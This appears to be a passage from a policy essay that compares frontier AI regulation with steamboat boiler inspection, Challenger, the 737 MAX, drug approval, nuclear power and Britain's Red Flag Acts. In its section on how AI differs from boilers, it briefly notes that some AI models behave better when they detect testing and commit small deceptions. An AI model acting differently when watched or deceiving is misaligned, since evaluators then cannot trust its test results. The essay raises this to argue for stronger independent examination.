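A near miss can also make people less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this in her account of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The night before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had argued against launching in freezing weather, because the rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints might fail. Engineers had found damaged rings after earlier flights, but the shuttle had always returned safely, so managers had come to treat the damage as acceptable.

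Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. An organisation breaks its own safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions the breach becomes the new standard. Nobody has to be reckless or dishonest. NASA's managers believed the launch was safe.

Their record was weaker evidence than it looked. The shuttle had flown 24 times before that launch. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been

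0.96<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.38

Steamboat crews who ran their boilers above the legal pressure could reason the same way. Most of their trips ended safely, and each safe trip made the limit seem more pointless.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are open to the same drift. They identify four causes, each of which they also find in earlier disasters:

- *Production pressure*: competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. At NASA, engineers who wanted to delay a launch ended up having to prove that it was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.
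- *False assurance*: people treat the absence of an accident as proof of safety, as NASA did with its rubber rings.
- *Structural secrecy*: ordinary divisions between departments keep a warning from the people who could act on it. Before the Three Mile Island accident, operators had got used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them.
- *Weak oversight*: regulators grow close to the companies they regulate. Boeing employees did much of the official safety work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019.

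AI companies are much younger than NASA or Boeing were when their accidents happened, and their products are harder to understand. Many safety researchers have left these companies, and some have publicly accused them of putting products before safety. If one generation of models causes no catastrophe, it becomes harder to argue for stricter tests on the next.

There is limited evidence that this has already happened. Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations that had famous disasters, so we cannot tell from their cases how often such drift ends in disaster. They acknowledge that departures and rewritten safety policies could also mean that companies are learning from experience. AI companies also discuss these risks far more than Boeing or NASA did, though the paper argues that awareness does not help much if the pressure to release products stays the same.

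They propose a test for whether a company is learning or drifting. If it is learning, its safety policy should change when it discovers something new about its models, whereas if it is drifting, the policy should loosen when competitors get ahead. OpenAI's ban on live internet access during frontier training looks like learning, since it made the rules stricter after an incident. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, when it decided to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited that decision in a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. A proper test would compare many changes at several companies with the dates of incidents and rival releases, because a single change can have several motives.

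Legislators could also become used to near misses. This did not happen with steamboats, where more explosions brought more petitions, but those explosions killed people. An AI incident that ends in a company report and a message marked as spam leaves legislators no deaths to respond to. After a dozen such reports, the next one may not make the news, even if the model involved is far more capable.

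### What legislators could pass after a disaster

Several proposals are ready. Brundage and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. It includes levels of assurance, a scheme to accredit auditors, and a nonprofit body to supervise them. They also suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence. This requirement could start before any general law.

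Their supervisory body is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which checks the firms that audit American companies. Congress created that board in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. A Senate committee had approved the bill a week before WorldCom revealed its false accounts, and the full Senate passed it 97 to 0. As with the steamboat bill of 1852, the bill was already drafted when public anger peaked.

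Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators who do not depend on developers for money or access and can publish what they find. They also recommend an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines American plane crashes independently of the airlines and the aviation regulator. Inside the companies, they would require developers to have positive evidence of safety before each wider release and managers to answer staff objections in writing.

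California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, is also a finished text that a legislature in a hurry could copy. As *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have created a Board of Frontier Models. A legislature that copied the bill would also copy its flawed cost threshold.

If legislators tend to respond to a disaster by passing whichever bill is furthest along, which bill that is matters more than how quickly they vote. A developer that expects a disaster has a reason to keep a weak bill moving through Congress, so that frightened legislators will have it ready to pass. People who want stronger rules have the same reason to finish their drafts, find sponsors and answer technical objections before a disaster happens.

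A disaster can also direct attention to the wrong danger. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, legislators might write detailed rules about hacking and ignore biological weapons. They might also demand the most impressive safeguard anyone has proposed, whether or not it exists yet. A law that immediately required the two highest levels of audit, which are not yet feasible, would repeat the mistake made with the fusible alloy.

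A weak law can take years to replace, because legislators can say that they have already dealt with the problem. Congress took 14 years to replace the law it passed after the *Moselle* explosion. Legislators could reduce this risk by following Massachusetts and giving an expert body the power to write and revise the technical rules. They could also make the law expire on a set date unless they renew it, so that they have to review the evidence when they are less frightened.

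Waiting for a disaster would be a poor strategy even if disasters reliably produced good laws. Barkett and colleagues point out that investigators could work out what went wrong with the *Challenger* and the 737 MAX, and the organisations involved survived to change their practices. A large enough AI failure might leave too little evidence to explain it, or do damage that no later law could repair.

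## Whether lessons from boilers carry over to frontier AI

Legislators who do not want to wait for an AI disaster have to learn from machines that have already failed. The argument that boilers can teach them something has four steps:

1. Inspection made boilers safer.
2. It did so because of conditions that people can identify, such as definite rules and independent inspectors.
3. The same conditions made other dangerous industries safer.
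4. Frontier AI resembles those industries in the ways that matter.

The steamboat accident figures support the claim that inspection helped, although they cannot show exactly how much. The rest of the argument has weaker support.

### Which conditions made the difference

The steamboat laws showed that known causes and the threat of lawsuits were not enough, and that insurance was not necessary. They cannot show which of the other conditions mattered most, because in 1852 Congress simultaneously introduced definite rules, salaried inspectors and the power to stop a boat.

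Three other American industries help to separate them.

| Case | Known causes | Inspectable rules | Independent inspectors | Liability | Insurance | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1906–37 | Partly | For labels, not safety | Yes, but only after sale | Weak | Minor | No single disaster |
| Drugs, from 1938 | Partly | Evidence of safety before sale | Yes, with power to block a drug | Weak at first | Minor | Sulfanilamide deaths |
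| Aviation, from 1926 | Partly | Yes | Yes, but they also promoted flying | Yes | Voluntary | Many crashes, no single trigger |
| Nuclear power, before 1979 | Better for equipment than for operators' mistakes | Yes | Yes | Capped | Compulsory | None |
| Nuclear power, after 1979 | Improved | Yes | Yes, including some based at each plant | Capped | Compulsory | Three Mile Island |

Drugs come closest to a clean test. The federal law of 1906 dealt mainly with labels, and officials could act only once a product was on sale. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the law did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, wanted to sell the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide as a liquid, so its chemist dissolved it in poisonous diethylene glycol. The company checked the flavour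 but not the toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Officials could seize the remaining bottles only because the label said "elixir," which falsely implied that the medicine contained alcohol.

In 1938 Congress required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This requirement was the main change from 1937, since toxicology and the courts were much the same.

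This mattered most in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was thin and kept asking for more. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but officials counted only 17 in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples for trials.

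Kelsey did not suspect birth defects when she first objected to thalidomide. She stopped a danger that nobody had yet identified, because the company had to produce evidence and could not. West Germany had no such review, so thalidomide allows a comparison of outcomes with and without review, which the steamboats never did. But after Congress tightened the American system in 1962, many new drugs reached patients in the United States years later than patients in Britain.

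No single disaster led to federal regulation of aviation. Manufacturers and airlines wanted federal rules because people were afraid to fly, and under the Air Commerce Act of 1926 the Commerce Department licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated crashes. Brundage and colleagues think this shared interest in safety helped produce commercial aviation's exceptional record. Flying became much safer in the 1930s, but all-metal airliners and radio navigation were also spreading then, as better pumps had among steamboats around 1850.

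The department also ran the navigation system whose failures it investigated. After a crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, its investigators blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department. In 1938, Congress moved crash investigations to a separate board.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a test of what happens when inspectors become less independent and most other conditions stay the same. According to Brundage and colleagues, the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing certify 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency, 39 percent reported undue pressure from managers and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two crashes killed 346 people. The design was flawed because a control system relied on one sensor, but an examiner with no delivery deadline would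 have had less reason to approve it.

Nuclear power had detailed rules, federal inspectors and compulsory insurance before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, but it lacked a way to learn from near misses. In the accident, a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the crew noticed in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer tried to have other plants warned, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

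After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed inspectors at every plant, operators trained on realistic simulators, and the industry's new institute circulated reports of faults. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times. By the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. The drop is good evidence that plants ran more smoothly, but only indirect evidence about the risk of meltdowns.

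Japan had nuclear inspectors too, but Kierans and colleagues cite research that found habitual "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts before the Fukushima disaster. The plants complied with formal procedures while serious dangers went unaddressed. The nuclear regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Of the proposed conditions, these cases most strongly support having examiners who do not depend on the company and requiring the company to show evidence before the public bears the risk. They give less support to insurance or a prior catastrophe. But independent inspectors did not prevent the *General Slocum* disaster. Drugs, aviation and nuclear power also make inspection look more reliable than it is, since they are famous partly because their regulators have done well.

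### Britain's Red Flag Acts

People who fear that governments will regulate AI too early often cite Britain's Locomotive Acts. The act of 1865 limited steam vehicles on roads to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* calls the acts "a spectacular regulatory miscalculation" and repeats the common view that Britain lost its early lead in motor cars because of them, though it says in a footnote that proving this is beyond its scope.

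The act was less foolish in 1865 than it sounds now. It covered traction engines that weighed up to 14 tons, and one member of Parliament described machines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide. Fatal accidents had already happened. Another member, Mr Ayrton, argued that slow engines would block traffic and that 10 miles an hour might be better in London than 2. The act did not drive steam off the roads, since perhaps 8,000 steam threshing engines still travelled on them in the 1890s.

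Parliament dropped the national requirement to carry a flag in 1878, seven years before Karl Benz built his first car. It kept the speed limits and still required a man to walk ahead, now by at least 20 yards. In 1881 a court applied the acts to a steam tricycle, so rules for heavy engines also covered the light cars that came later.

Some people did abandon their vehicles or get fined because of these rules. Motorcycle Timeline's *1890-1899* quotes the English inventor Edward Butler as saying in 1890 that he had abandoned the petrol-driven cycle he had built because the authorities did not allow it on the roads. In January 1896 a Kent policeman saw William Arnold's Benz going at about 8 miles an hour. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* reports that Arnold's fines and costs came to more than £4, partly because nobody was walking in front of the car.

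The economic argument that the acts caused a delay is also plausible. Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, concludes that the acts markedly reduced the incentive to invent until 1896, when Parliament exempted light vehicles. In a French race of June 1895, the cars that finished averaged nearly 12 miles an hour. Few people in Britain would buy such a car while the law limited it to 4 miles an hour.

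There is much less evidence of lasting harm. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (2015) quotes a writer who thought the 1865 act had stopped innovation in powered road transport for more than 25 years. For most of that time there were no petrol cars to hold back, though the act may have discouraged lighter steam carriages. The Buchanan Report's *The growth of motor traffic* (1963) put the delay to the motor car at only "a few years." By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles.

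British manufacturers also caught up quickly by one measure. Foreman-Peck counts 334 firms that started making cars in Britain between 1895 and 1904, compared with 322 in France and 94 in Germany. The petrol car was invented in Germany, which had no comparable national restriction, so the law cannot be the only reason countries differed. But the number of firms is a poor guide to how many cars they made, and many British firms were weak. In 1900 the motoring pioneer John Scott Montagu blamed unsound finance and company boards with too few practical motorists, according to Veteran Car Run.

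The acts therefore probably held British motoring back for several years, but not for a generation. Parliament's worst mistake was defining a locomotive so broadly that the rules covered a machine nobody had foreseen, and then taking ten years to fix it. The new limit of 14 miles an hour also soon went out of date. It nearly matched the average speed in a French race in September 1896, but by March 1900 the racing average was 30.8 miles an hour. A fixed number in an AI law could also become too strict, or it could be too loose, as California's computing threshold is when capable models fall below it.

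### How frontier AI differs from boilers

**Learning from accidents.** Steamboat inspectors could soon see whether their work was helping. On the old trend there would have been about 22 explosions on the western rivers in 1853, and there were 5. If 22 was the true average and explosions came at random, the chance of five or fewer was about 1 in 65,000. Now suppose an AI catastrophe would happen once in 50 years on average, and a law halves that risk. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is

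e<sup>−0.2</sup> ≈ 0.82 without the law

e<sup>−0.1</sup> ≈ 0.90 with it

Ten years without a disaster would be almost no evidence of whether a frontier AI law worked. Regulators would have to count smaller failures, as nuclear regulators do. AI systems produce plenty of these, but it is harder to know which ones matter than in a nuclear plant, where engineers can trace how a stuck valve leads to a meltdown. Nobody can yet say which of a model's small deceptions would lead to something worse.

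Unlike boilers, some AI models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. This strengthens the case for examiners who can check more than test results.

Inspectors had to test every boiler because each one rusted in its own way. Copies of an AI model start out the same, so one thorough examination can cover millions of uses, much as approval of an aircraft design covers every plane built to it. This makes inspection cheaper for each user, but any fault the examiners miss will be in every copy.

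The standard western boiler changed little in decades, while AI developers release new models every few months. Aviation shows that inspectors can cope with rapid change. In the ten years after 1926, airlines moved from fabric-covered biplanes to the all-metal DC-3, and officials assessed each new design as it came. Rapid change is a reason to keep technical numbers out of statutes and to have inspectors who can judge something new. Nuclear power's record is less encouraging on this point than it seems, because American regulators spent the two decades after Three Mile Island mostly overseeing existing designs.

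A boiler explosion killed people on the boat and nearby, but other boats kept running. The country could therefore learn by trial and error, although many people died in the process. Trial and error would not be a safe way to learn about engineered epidemics, so the case for requiring evidence before release is stronger for the most dangerous AI abilities than it was for boilers.

**Deliberate misuse.** An inspector who found that a boiler was sound had dealt with most of the danger, but an AI model can work exactly as its developer intended and still help a criminal. Nuclear regulators face a similar problem, and they require plants to guard their fuel as well as run their reactors safely. AI inspectors would likewise have to check a developer's security against theft and its safeguards against misuse.

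**Number of companies.** In 1856 about 50 local inspectors dealt with 1,122 steamers, or roughly 22 each. If a dozen companies were developing frontier models, 50 inspectors would be enough to place four in each. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* suggests nuclear regulation as a model, because its inspectors have offices at the plants but report to independent regional officials. Working on site helps inspectors learn, but it may also make them sympathetic to the company. A large AI company also has far more political influence than the owner of one steamboat.

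Having only a few leading companies to inspect helps less once others catch up. According to the same article, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> training operations and reportedly cost $6.3 million. It outscored frontier models from only a few months earlier on one test of general ability. Inspectors could learn about a new danger from the leading companies first, but they might have only months before many more companies could reproduce it.

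Federal inspectors could reach every steamboat on the Mississippi, but people can use an AI model far from the country where a company trained it. Aviation also crosses borders, and countries have agreed on minimum safety standards for it since 1944. However, a government can bar an unsafe foreign airline from landing, and it cannot easily keep out a model that people can download.

Some researchers would instead control advanced AI chips, as governments control nuclear material. Chips are physical objects and come from few suppliers. But Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that the release of a trained model could undermine controls on hardware. National inspection would therefore leave some danger untouched. It could still reduce the danger from companies within a country's reach, which for the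 United States include several of the world's leading developers.

Together, these differences weaken the case for copying the yearly boiler test, but they mostly strengthen the case for independent examiners who have wide access and can demand evidence before release.

### How others have used the comparison

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* uses history to criticise SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill. It concludes from the history of steamboats that AI law should be specific and that a central agency should enforce it, and from the Red Flag Acts that legislators should not restrict a technology they do not understand. But the Red Flag Acts were also very specific. Members of Parliament debated whether the man with the flag should walk 60 or 100 yards ahead of the vehicle. The two lessons are compatible only if somebody can revise specific rules quickly, which the article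 also recommends.

The article's case for a central agency relies heavily on the *Sultana* disaster of 1865. Better enforcement is a reasonable lesson from that disaster, but explosions had become much rarer before Congress created a more centralised service in 1871. The article also says that steamboat safety needed no massive reform after 1871, which is hard to accept given the *General Slocum* fire.

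The article's comparison with drugs is partly right. It likens the 1906 law's focus on ingredient labels to SB 1047's focus on computing power. But computing power only determined which models the bill covered, and the bill then required their developers to assess and reduce the dangers. The article also compares the models the bill left out to the cosmetics the 1906 law left out, which is a closer parallel. The article's strongest lesson is that a company should have to show that its product is safe before selling it. The sulfanilamide and thalidomide cases support this well, though the article discusses neither.

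The nuclear comparison has a much larger literature. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power, and found that many do not depend on AI being like nuclear technology. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, and others use nuclear history as a warning. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. A plan that locks in one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason.

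That warning follows from its case, since governments still distrust proposals that favour their rivals. Hatz also thinks failed plans are useful because they make bold proposals respectable. They may, but a proposal that serious people once considered may still not work. The review also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it cannot show how many researchers examined the nuclear comparison and found nothing useful in it. The writers on domestic safety have the strongest evidence because they can study many reactors over many years, while those on the race for the bomb have one case and cannot know what would have happened otherwise.

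Writers also disagree about how closely AI rules should follow those of older industries. Kierans and colleagues describe some who would transfer existing controls with few changes and others who would add constant monitoring after release, but themselves favour taking different tools from different industries. The record supports this approach, since drug law is the best model for requiring evidence before release, aviation for separating investigators from regulators, and nuclear power for learning from near misses.

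Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* draws nearly the opposite lesson, that governments should regulate a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. It compares regulating AI itself to regulating the wind. As evidence, it says that Americans regulated the effects of railroads, such as rates and worker safety, but not the tracks and switches.

American railroad history does not support this, because officials reduced harmful effects by regulating the equipment that caused them. In 1893 Congress required trains to have automatic couplers and power brakes, because workers were losing hands or dying while joining cars together. In 1911 it created federal inspectors for locomotive boilers, and accidents from failures of those boilers and their fittings fell by about half in four years. The federal government has also set standards for tracks since 1971.

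The steamboat laws support the same conclusion, since the act that regulated the boilers themselves worked better than the one that relied largely on punishment. Brookings's advice makes more sense where the harm depends on how a business uses a model. For example, an employer that uses AI to reject job applicants unfairly should answer to the agency that already enforces employment law, whichever model it bought.
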